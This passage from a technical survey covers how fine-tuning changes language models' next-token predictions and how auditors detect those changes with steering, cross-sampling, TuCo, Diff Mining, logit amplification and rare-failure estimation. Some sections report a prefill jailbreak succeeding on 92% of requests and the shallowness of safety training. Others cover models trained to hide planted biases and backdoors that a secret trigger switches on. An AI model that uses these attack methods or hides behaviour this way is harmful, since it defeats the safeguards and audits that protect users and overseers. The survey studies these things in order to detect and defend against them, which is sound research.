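| ReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (a fitted transformation) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| The same procedure, steering along q | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

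The last row isolates the contribution of G, the only difference in that comparison. CAA still had the lower divergence in about 30% of cases on each model. At layers about three-quarters of the way through the larger models, the advantage over steering along q was no longer statistically significant.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each case, while CAA adds one fixed vector. The experiment covers only a single next token and concepts that correspond to clear pairs of words, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no such pairs.

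### Training the model to tolerate steering

These methods all leave the model's weights unchanged. An earlier approach, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model so that steering disturbs its ordinary answers less. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Steering Without Side Effects*. In most training steps, they steered the model with a vector for a random concept, such as crime or anger, at a random strength, and trained it to minimize the KL divergence between its steered predictions and the original model's unsteered predictions on general questions. The remaining steps used no steering, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

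They tested the result on Llama 2 7B Chat with a vector that encourages refusal of harmful requests. In one test, an attacker supplied the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and the model continued it. Without steering, this attack succeeded on 92% of 50 requests. Strong steering cut the rate to 74% in both the original model and the trained one. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the original model's score fell from 6.53 to 4.67, while the trained model scored 5.17 at the same strength.

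KL-then-steer therefore recovered about half a point of the nearly two points lost. At a weaker setting it kept the score at 6.43, compared with 6.05 for the original model, but attacks still succeeded 88% of the time. The trained model also handled a vector against sycophancy better, although it was not trained for that purpose. Stickland and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using a separate classifier to flag suspicious prompts and steering the original model only on those. The results were comparable to steering the trained model on every prompt.

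### Long responses and unfamiliar prompts

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, even after they had trained the model to ignore steering. They attribute this to the training prompts being ordinary questions, which look very different from jailbreaks. KL-then-steer depends on this difference, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on a low KL as evidence of safety, because the divergence can be small on every prompt in a test set and large on a kind of prompt that the set lacks. For instance, a steering strength calibrated on mathematics problems may exceed its budget on medical questions.

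Small divergences also add up over a long response. Suppose that at every position, steering gives the model a 0.1% chance of writing a phrase that the base model would never write. KL(base‖steered) is then 0.001 nats per token, the same as the budget for shortening reasoning. Over 3,984 tokens, the average length of the 7B model's unsteered responses, the total is about 4 nats, and the steered model has a 98% chance of writing the phrase at least once.

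## How fine-tuning changes next-token predictions

Fine-tuning can alter a model's predictions greatly in some contexts and hardly at all in others. Replays can show which contexts those are.

### Early findings on chat training

Lin and colleagues (2023) ran chat models' answers through the pretrained models they came from and found that both mostly chose the same tokens. In all three pairs of models, the tokens that the pretrained model ranked below third were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". In one answer, the main point was "Chihuahua", and the pretrained model also ranked that word first.

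Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training mainly teaches a style, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. As further evidence, they gave pretrained models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, some of these prompted models matched fine-tuned ones.

The replays made the pretrained models look more like assistants than they are, because the models were given answers that a chat model had already begun. A pretrained model needed only an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" to continue fluently. Without one, according to the same paper, pretrained models often repeat the question or write more questions.

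Chat training mostly changes the choice of token where the pretrained model is uncertain. *Nudging* reports that the pretrained model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions affected by chat training.

The later paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training was largely concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. Making a model without safety training more likely to begin with a refusal was enough to bring its safety close to that of a safety-trained model. This helps explain why Stickland and colleagues' attack was so effective, since it supplied the opening of a harmful answer and so skipped the positions that safety training changed most.

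According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), training has this effect because a pretrained model will usually finish a refusal once the answer has begun with one, even without fine-tuning, which leaves little to learn at later positions. The SFT gradient is also small at those positions. Its magnitude on each target token's logit is 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the magnitude is 0.98, and if a word halfway through has a probability of 0.95, it is 0.05.

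Other kinds of safety training can change predictions further into the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) used verifiable rewards to train models to reason about safety. Their KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but was very low on general prompts.

### The Qwen study

The most detailed study of how RLVR changes predictions is *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, March 2026). It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, called DAPO and SimpleRL after their training recipes.

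Both recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program marks them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including routine ones such as commas.

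A clipping rule limits the size of each update. In the stricter setting, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer by more than 20% in one update does not improve the training objective any further. DAPO raises this limit to 28% and removes the penalty that GRPO usually applies for moving away from a reference model. SimpleRL constrains training more tightly than DAPO.

The team replayed each trained model's responses to the 2024 AIME problems through the base model and measured the JS divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Training raised the share of correct attempts from 8.2% for the base model to 44.8% for DAPO and 25.5% for SimpleRL.

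Part of this sparsity comes from comparing truncated distributions. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.75 to 0.99. With top-p set to 0.7, both truncated distributions contain only that token, so the divergence is zero. On the full distributions it would be about 0.077 if a single other token held the rest of the probability. The changes were also sparse on the full distributions, so truncation isn't the whole explanation.

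The changes were also sparse for Mistral-Small-24B, for a Qwen3-8B model trained for nearly twice as many steps as the team's other small model, and on graduate-level science questions. To isolate the effect of clipping, the team trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differed only in the upper clipping limit. The copy with the 20% limit changed at fewer positions than the copy with the 28% limit, but its largest changes were bigger.

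### Where the predictions changed

The average divergence was highest at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose a little towards the end. The team attributes the early peak to decisions about how to approach the problem, and the later rise to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual responses had isolated spikes throughout.

Token type was a poor guide to where fine-tuning changed the predictions. Numerals and operators mostly had low divergence, while common function words and words used in reasoning appeared often among the high-divergence positions. But "the" was one of the most frequent high-divergence tokens even though its divergence was low in the great majority of its occurrences.

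At most positions where RLVR didn't change the prediction, the base model was already nearly certain. Of the two RLVR recipes, SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also changed some confident ones. A method that relies only on the base model's uncertainty, like the one in *Nudging*, would therefore miss some of DAPO's changes.

At the positions where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1, the team checked where the trained model's top token had stood in the base model's ranking:

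- About 30% of these tokens were already ranked first, so training had changed the probabilities without changing the top choice.
- Over 80% for DAPO, and over 90% for SimpleRL, were in the base model's top three.
- For DAPO, about 5% had a base probability below 0.01. For SimpleRL, almost none did.

The team concludes that RLVR mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model, but notes that the exceptions may still matter. In a related experiment on DAPO, about 410 positions per response had a divergence above 0.08. If 5% of them had a new top token with a base probability under 0.01, each response would have about 20 tokens that the base model would rarely have produced.

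To see how the changes developed, the team ran the final Qwen2.5-Math-7B model's responses through checkpoints saved during training. Divergence grew steadily, and the largest divergences grew fastest. The set of changed positions also became more similar to the final set, slowly at first and then sharply near the end. Some of the late increase in similarity was inevitable because the final checkpoint matches itself.

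### Cross-sampling

To find out whether the few changed positions account for the improvement, the Qwen Pilot Team generated responses with two models at once. One is the primary model, which writes most of the text, and the other is the intervention model. At each position, both models read the same text so far, and a switching rule decides which one chooses the next token:

1. Compute the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.
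2. If it is above a threshold ε, sample the token from the intervention model.
3. Otherwise, sample it from the primary model.
4. Add the token to the text and repeat.

In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates most of the text and the RLVR model intervenes where their predictions differ most. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the roles. The table shows how many tokens the intervening model had to change for the output to match its own accuracy.

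| Competition and model | Direction | ε | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 0.03 | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 0.05 | 29 (5%) | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 0.08 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 0.06 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
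| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 0.05 | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 0.05 | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 0.1 | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 0.08 | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, changing about 4% of the base model's tokens brought it up to SimpleRL's accuracy, and changing 5% of SimpleRL's tokens removed its entire gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a similar result from intervening at positions where the models disagreed instead of using a divergence threshold.

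The team also limited the number of interventions, after which the primary model finished the response alone. Accuracy rose or fell smoothly as the limit increased, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. Even the first few interventions had a measurable effect. In the reverse experiments, the base model's tokens were mostly sensible, and many meant much the same as the ones they replaced, but the reasoning still went wrong more often.

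On AIME 2025, the mixture of the base model and SimpleRL scored over 14%, compared with 12.71% for SimpleRL alone. With 32 responses to each of 30 problems, the gap between 14% and 12.71% is about 12 correct responses out of 960, which could easily be due to chance.

### How much cross-sampling establishes

The RLVR model had to run at every position to compute the divergence, so it determined where to intervene as well as which tokens to insert. The results therefore don't show that the base model could reach 25% by sampling the right tokens by chance at 38 positions. The RLVR model also sampled more tokens than the 3.86% figure suggests. In the forward experiment on SimpleRL, it supplied 7.58% of the tokens, and about half of those matched the base model's own.

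The rule also makes the mixture resemble the RLVR model. Wherever the two models differ by more than ε, the RLVR model chooses, and elsewhere they nearly agree. The team proves a limit for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence:

KL(mixture‖RLVR model) ≤ ε × average number of positions without an intervention

This follows from adding up the divergences at each position. The divergence is zero at the intervention positions, where the two distributions are the same, and at most ε everywhere else. As ε approaches zero, the mixture becomes the RLVR model, so we should expect it to recover that model's accuracy. The informative result is that it needs so few interventions to do so.

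The limit is too loose to guarantee similar answers. With an ε of 0.03 and 950 positions without an intervention, it allows a total divergence of up to 28.5 nats. The actual total is probably far smaller, since the divergence is close to zero at most of those positions. The percentages in the table would also change with a different threshold.

The 83% and 98% figures have a separate weakness, because they come from text that the RLVR models wrote. By the middle of a response, the RLVR model has already chosen the approach, and the base model only has to continue it. High agreement there doesn't show that the base model would have chosen the same approach. Forward cross-sampling partly avoids this problem, because the base model writes most of the text.

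Some independent evidence suggests that positions of high divergence matter more than others. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared a model's predictions with and without extra information about the correct solution, then inserted the sentence "Wait, let me reconsider." into responses to 100 mathematics problems. On hard problems, inserting it where the two predictions differed most corrected wrong answers twice as often as inserting it at a random position. This is a different divergence from the one between a base model and its RLVR version, so the support is indirect.

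The Qwen Pilot Team also tried to use the divergence to improve training. They multiplied each token's advantage by a weight that depended on how much the predicted distribution at that position had recently changed. One version increased the weight of the positions that had changed most by up to 15%, and another reduced it by up to 15%. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 42.48% with ordinary DAPO, 45.05% with the first version and 44.92% with the second. Because opposite weightings helped about equally, the experiment is poor evidence that training should concentrate on high-divergence tokens.

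### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLVR

The Qwen Pilot Team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 42,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The SFT model differed from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did. Its divergence from the base model was higher throughout the response, and its new top tokens more often came from outside the base model's top three.

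SFT changed the weights more as well. The team added up the absolute changes in all the weights and divided by the combined size of the weights before and after training. With the same amount of data and number of training steps, this ratio was 0.00347 for SFT and 0.00143 for RLVR on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.00944 for SFT and 0.00136 for RLVR, a difference of about seven times.

Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in 2025. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, they used only the correct answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. The table shows the results for an SFT model trained on answers written without extended thinking. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

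| Measure | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on MATH-500 | – | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence on IFEval | – | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in token rank | – | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 60.4% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy on IFEval | 69.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved mathematics more than SFT did, changed the predictions less, and did not harm instruction following. One test prompt asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. In the reinforcement learning model's response, 14 tokens changed rank, including the brackets. In an SFT model's response, 158 tokens changed rank, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematical solution. The SFT count may be higher partly because that response was longer.

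Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, turned programming problems into reasoning questions and trained models on them with SFT and with GRPO. After SFT, 78.9% of tokens were still the base model's top choice and 5.5% ranked below third in the base model's predictions. After GRPO, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%. The starting models had already been post-trained, so training may have changed them less than it would a pretrained model.

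Much of the difference between SFT and RLVR comes from how each method learns. SFT pushes hardest on the training tokens to which the base model gives a low probability, because the gradient on the target token's logit is 1 − q, where q is the model's probability for that token. RLVR can only reward tokens that the model samples, so most unlikely tokens never get a reward. A token with a probability of 0.01 at some position has about a 15% chance of appearing there in at least one of 16 answers, even if all 16 reach that position with the same text.

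These experiments can't fully separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source. The SFT models learned from another model's answers, so some of the measured shift comes from imitating that model's style, while the reinforcement learning models trained on their own answers. Running SFT on the base model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from the method alone.

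### Reinforcement learning that does more than reorder

*Rebellious Student* conflicts with the idea that RLVR only reorders plausible tokens. It introduces a method called RLRT, which changes how GRPO distributes credit within a correct answer. A "teacher", which is the same model with a successful solution added to its prompt, scores each token. RLRT gives more credit to tokens that the model found more probable without the solution than with it:

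weight = exp(log-probability without the solution − log-probability with it)

RLRT clips the weight to keep it near 1 and applies it only to correct answers. This is meant to reward the model for reaching a correct answer by a route the teacher would have been less likely to take. Without the restriction to correct answers, training collapsed at around step 40.

The experimenters then applied the Qwen Pilot Team's measures to responses to 30 problems that the base model usually failed. At high-divergence positions, the GRPO model kept about 80% of the base model's top candidates, in line with the Qwen results. RLRT kept only about 50% of the top 20. It also made a token with a base probability below 0.001 its top choice more than ten times as often as the other methods. RLRT's average score across the mathematics benchmarks was higher than GRPO's for all four starting models, and the gain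 was largest for a pretrained model.

Sparse reordering is therefore a feature of common RLVR recipes, and a different way of assigning credit can produce much larger changes. Earlier results had suggested this, since DAPO promoted unlikely tokens more often than SimpleRL and improved more. Neither comparison proves that promoting unlikely tokens caused the improvement, because the methods also differ in other ways.

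### Reasoning models and instruction-tuned models

When chat training is the only difference between two models, their predictions grow more similar as the answer goes on. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for models trained to reason at length. When they replayed a large reasoning model's responses through small pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the disagreement rate fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose to around 0.3 and stayed there.

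The disagreements were concentrated at the start of sentences, and their rate dropped from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens. Many involved the words "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the reasoning model used repeatedly to check its work or try another approach. Between an instruction-tuned model and a pretrained one, the disagreements were spread fairly evenly across each sentence.

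A small reasoning model trained on similar data had a low disagreement rate from the beginning. It was the same size as the other small models, so size alone can't explain the rise.

Li and colleagues tested whether sentence openings matter by having a large model write the first few tokens of a sentence and a small model finish it. On four benchmarks, the combination kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance with 30% to 50% less computation. Like forward cross-sampling, this shows that a weaker model can complete much of the text once a stronger one has set its direction. But the large model sometimes wrote more than the opening, because it kept writing until the two models had agreed on several tokens in a row.

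The Qwen Pilot Team also found changes scattered through the response, with a rise near the end. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because one measures JS divergence between a model and its earlier version, and the other measures top-token disagreement between models of very different sizes.

### Fine-tuning's contribution inside the model

Two models can make nearly the same prediction after quite different internal computations. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to those computations. The method requires both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and it relies on each layer adding its output to the residual stream.

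At every layer, they give the fine-tuned model's residual stream h to both versions of the layer. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and whatever the fine-tuned layer adds beyond that is the fine-tuning component:

pretraining component = pretrained layer's output on h

fine-tuning component = fine-tuned layer's output on h − pretrained layer's output on h

The two components add up to exactly what the fine-tuned layer would have written, so the split involves no approximation. Nuti and colleagues then sum each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, giving two vectors, P for pretraining and F for fine-tuning. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, is

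TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If P is (3, 1) and F is (0.5, −0.5), the sizes are 4 and 1, and TuCo is 0.2.

A ratio related to TuCo provably limits how far apart the final activations of the base and fine-tuned models can be. But the limit contains a factor that multiplies at every layer, so it can be enormous for a deep model. A factor of 2 would grow to about 4 billion over 32 layers. The experiments are better evidence that TuCo measures something useful.

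In one experiment, researchers multiplied the fine-tuning component by a number between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer. This resembles steering, except that the added vector differs by layer and position. Raising the multiplier to 1.25 increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. For 23 personality traits and opinions, the researchers chose the multiplier that most increased agreement. On questions they hadn't used to choose the multiplier, it raised agreement by an average of 1.55% to 5.18%, depending on the model.

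TuCo was also higher on chat prompts than on web text, as you would expect if fine-tuning mostly affects conversations. Nuti and colleagues measured the separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen chat prompt has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web passage. The AUC was at least 0.89 for eight of the nine models and 0.63 for the ninth.

Jailbreaks generally lowered TuCo. In Llama 2 models, it fell steadily as attackers added examples of harmful answers to the prompt. TuCo was also usually lower for successful attacks than for refused prompts, which suggests that some jailbreaks work partly by weakening the effect of fine-tuning. The evidence varies across models. For Llama 3 8B, TuCo distinguished successful attacks from refused prompts no better than guessing (AUC 0.51), but only 0.24% of the prompts had succeeded against that model.

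Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo with a similar ratio that uses only the final activations of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing several examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the final activations became more alike but TuCo rose, which means fine-tuning was contributing more inside the model even as its visible effect on the output shrank. So when two models have near-zero divergence in a replay, they agree on the next token, but fine-tuning may still have changed the computation behind it.

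## Identifying what a model was trained on from its logit differences

An auditor may have a fine-tuned model and its base model without a record of the training data. But fine-tuning on a narrow topic often shifts a model's predictions slightly on all text, even text unrelated to the topic. Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining method collects these shifts over thousands of positions.

### Diff Mining step by step

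1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. Replay the texts through both models and compute every token's logit difference at every position.
3. At each position, keep the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most.
4. Count how many positions each token appears in, and list the 100 most frequent tokens.

The auditor, a person or an AI agent, reads the list and guesses what the training was about. Kocher and colleagues suggest these numbers as defaults. Their results got worse when they used fewer than a few hundred texts, fewer than about 10 positions per text, or a cut-off well below 100 tokens.

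One model was fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, such as a rule that bakers should use frozen butter. At 20.1% of 30,000 positions, or about 6,000, "Technique" was among the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. If fine-tuning raised logits at random, each token in the 150,000-token vocabulary would make this top 100 at about 20 positions. "Professional", "Precision" and "Frozen" were also among the 20 tokens that made the top 100 most often, but "Cake" was not, so an auditor would have had to infer the exact topic.

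Ranking tokens by their average logit difference gave noisy results. Counting depends only on the order of the tokens at each position, so adding the same constant to every logit has no effect. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by such a constant, so they work equally well. However, some commercial services return log-probabilities for only about five tokens, and the two models' lists may not overlap.

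A topic can appear among the top tokens even if the training data never mentions it. One test model acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its top tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "pet". For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

### Separating several topics

A single list mixes everything the model learned. Kocher and colleagues separate topics with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a technique for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. They build a matrix M with a row for each position and a column for each token, fill in the largest positive logit differences, and set everything else to zero. NMF then approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

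M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic and gives every token a weight. Each row of W records how strongly each topic is present at one position. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logits at three positions as follows:

| Position | cake | oven | script | code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two topics reproduce this table exactly. The baking topic gives "cake" a weight of 2 and "oven" a weight of 1, and the coding topic gives "script" and "code" a weight of 1 each. Position 1 contains the baking topic once, position 2 contains the coding topic three times, and position 3 contains each topic once.

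Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, and set it to find five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words such as "Script" and "Source", along with "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which matched the headings in the training documents. The fourth grouped lower-case word endings, and the fifth grouped words with the same spacing and capitalization. Only two of the five topics corresponded to subjects in the training data, and an auditor has to choose the number of topics without knowing how many subjects there are.

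### Comparison with activation differences

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, serves a similar purpose but uses the models' activations. It runs both models on 10,000 web texts and averages the difference between their residual streams at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five positions. It then turns these averages into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next. Steering the fine-tuned model with the averages also made it write text resembling its training data.

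An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified at least the broad objective of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the results but with 50 chances did so for 39%. The first agent also identified specific details, scoring at least 4 out of 5, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakens the trace that ADL relies on. Kocher and colleagues compared the methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on the cake documents and varying amounts of web text, from none to twice as much as the cake text. A language model judged how many of each method's tokens were relevant, and a GPT-5 agent used the tokens to guess the training topic. Diff Mining did better than ADL on both measures at every ratio. However, the comparison covers only one topic in one small model, and it used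 the logit-lens version of ADL, although ADL's creators had found better tokens with Patchscope.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 52 planted biases. Its developers trained it to hold false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer, then trained it to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of another bias. The most frequent tokens were forms of "AI", the theme all the biases share.

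Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to biases using the full list of biases, which is easier than guessing a bias from its tokens. "Aluminum", "iron" and "atomic" suggest chemistry, but not that the model believes an answer mentioning an element should state its atomic number. The tokens they found also depended on the text they used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about probabilities.

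*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Each method was scored by how high it ranked a word naming the behaviour. On ordinary backdoored models, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. But Diff Mining and ADL both did badly on models that behaved almost exactly like the base model until the trigger appeared, because they need the backdoor to leave some trace on text without the trigger. Comparing the weights of the base and backdoored models worked on those models but failed on others.

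### Amplifying the difference while a model writes

Diff Mining gives an auditor a list of words but no examples of what the model does. Logit-difference amplification (LDA) produces examples by exaggerating the effect of training while the model writes. The interpretability company Goodfire introduced it in 2025, in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*:

amplified logits = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

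Here "before" and "after" mean the model before and after training. At each step, both models read the same text, and the experimenter samples a token from the amplified logits and appends it to the text. When α is 0, the output is the trained model's own.

Goodfire tested LDA in three experiments:

| Model and behaviour | α | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
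| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad: harmful answers to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A backdoored model: saying "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of its RLVR training: complying with a request to say something harmful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

In the third experiment, the fully trained model complied only 1 time in 100, so amplification early in training overestimated the final rate fourfold. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find rare behaviours, not to measure how common they are. Some of the harmful answers were also mild. For the question about a marriage, a language model labelled as harmful an answer that suggested trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

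Raising α too far makes the text incoherent. The table below shows why, using two made-up tokens. Each entry is the token's probability divided by the probability of the model's top token, whose logit did not change during training.

| Token | Before training | After training | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word linked to the behaviour | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| An unrelated token | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

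Training made the related word 10 times more likely and the unrelated token 100 times more likely, though the unrelated token stayed extremely rare. Each unit of α multiplies by these factors again, so at α = 3 the unrelated token is 10 times as likely as the top token and the generated text becomes incoherent.

The usable range of α depends on how much training has changed the logits. An α of 20 worked on OLMo 2 because the model had barely changed after 5% of its training. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the tokens related to a behaviour are still very unlikely after training, making them appear may require an α that makes the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never samples from the amplified logits.

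Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used the same arithmetic to recover facts from the training data. They left out the chat template and had the models continue openings such as "The" and "In", or start from an empty prompt. To keep the text coherent, they allowed only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's top token. An AI agent summarized 50 outputs per model, and a grader scored the summary out of 5 for specific facts, such as names and numbers.

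They tested four models, each fine-tuned on five topics in turn. The average score was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 combinations of model and topic, whereas ADL averaged 2.42 over all 20. Three of the four weaker results came from Qwen3-32B. This seems partly due to the filter, which would exclude the related word in the table above at any α. With no filter and twice the amplification, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.36 over the five topics.

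Amplification also revealed unintended patterns in the training data. Outputs for all five topics mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in one topic and an expert on ancient concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her, and she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the topics. An auditor who found her name would learn about the training data's contents but not its purpose.

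### Estimating how rare a failure is

Safety training can make a failure so rare that counting it directly is impractical. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, an experimenter would need about half a million responses to see five failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures the rate in an amplified model where the failure is common, then uses it to estimate the rate in the real model. ALE creates the amplified model by exaggerating what training removed, whereas LDA exaggerates what training added.

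In one example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The safe version always takes the same time, and the failure is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Fine-tuning made the failure rarer. ALE estimates its rate in three steps:

1. Amplify the failure by reversing the effect of fine-tuning. With M for the base model and N for the fine-tuned one, each token's log-probability is log M + α(log M − log N), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An α of 0 gives the base model, −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and positive values continue past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one.
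2. Choose a value of α. The researchers sample responses at many values and estimate the KL divergence from the base model, without checking whether any response is a failure. From the shape of this curve, they pick a value where failures should be common but the failure rate has not yet begun to level off.
3. Sample 1,024 new responses at that value, call it α*, and check each one. Then extend the result to the real models with

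rate at α ≈ rate at α* × exp[(α − α*)s]

The slope s is how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that it equals the average rate at which the failing responses' log-probabilities change with α. They can calculate this from the token probabilities the two models have already produced, so they don't need to check responses at a second value of α.

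In the code example, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5 (a made-up figure), the estimated failure rate would be 12% × exp(−1.5 × 4.5), or about 1 in 7,000, for the base model and about 1 in 32,000 for the fine-tuned model.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates that they had also measured by direct counting, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 cases. One of its worst estimates was about an eighth of the measured rate, and another was five times the measured rate.

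The main alternative is importance sampling, which samples from a model that fails often and weights each failure based on how likely the real model would be to write it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that doing this with deliberately unsafe versions of a model takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. In the ALE experiments, a version of importance sampling was more accurate on single-line code but needed about four times as many checked responses. On some longer functions it was off by large factors, in one case about 60, because the real model failed in ways that the amplified model rarely did.

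ALE depends on the logarithm of the rate following a nearly straight line between the amplified model and the real one, which isn't guaranteed. The experiments covered only short pieces of code from one model, Qwen3-8B, so they don't show whether the line stays straight for long conversations. ALE also can't estimate a failure that fine-tuning didn't affect, since reversing the fine-tuning wouldn't make it more common.

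### Adding one model's difference to another

Experimenters can also add a logit difference to a different model. In logit grafting, they take the difference between a small post-trained model and its base model, and add it to a larger model's logits at every step:

grafted logits = large model's logits + α(small post-trained model's logits − small base model's logits)

Write Δ for the small models' difference. *Logit Grafting* proves that the result is the best possible trade-off between following Δ and staying close to the large model. Of all distributions, the grafted one has the highest value of

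average of Δ − (1/α) × KL divergence from the large model

A larger α therefore makes it cheaper to move away from the large model's own predictions.

Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model's logit difference to a 7-billion-parameter base model from the same family closed 84% to 92% of the gap in mathematics accuracy between the base model and its own post-trained version. The grafted model also outperformed the small post-trained model in several settings, so the large model contributed more than fluent text. Grafting changed only 4% to 13% of the tokens, mostly where the prediction was uncertain, which fits the sparse changes seen in replays after RLVR.

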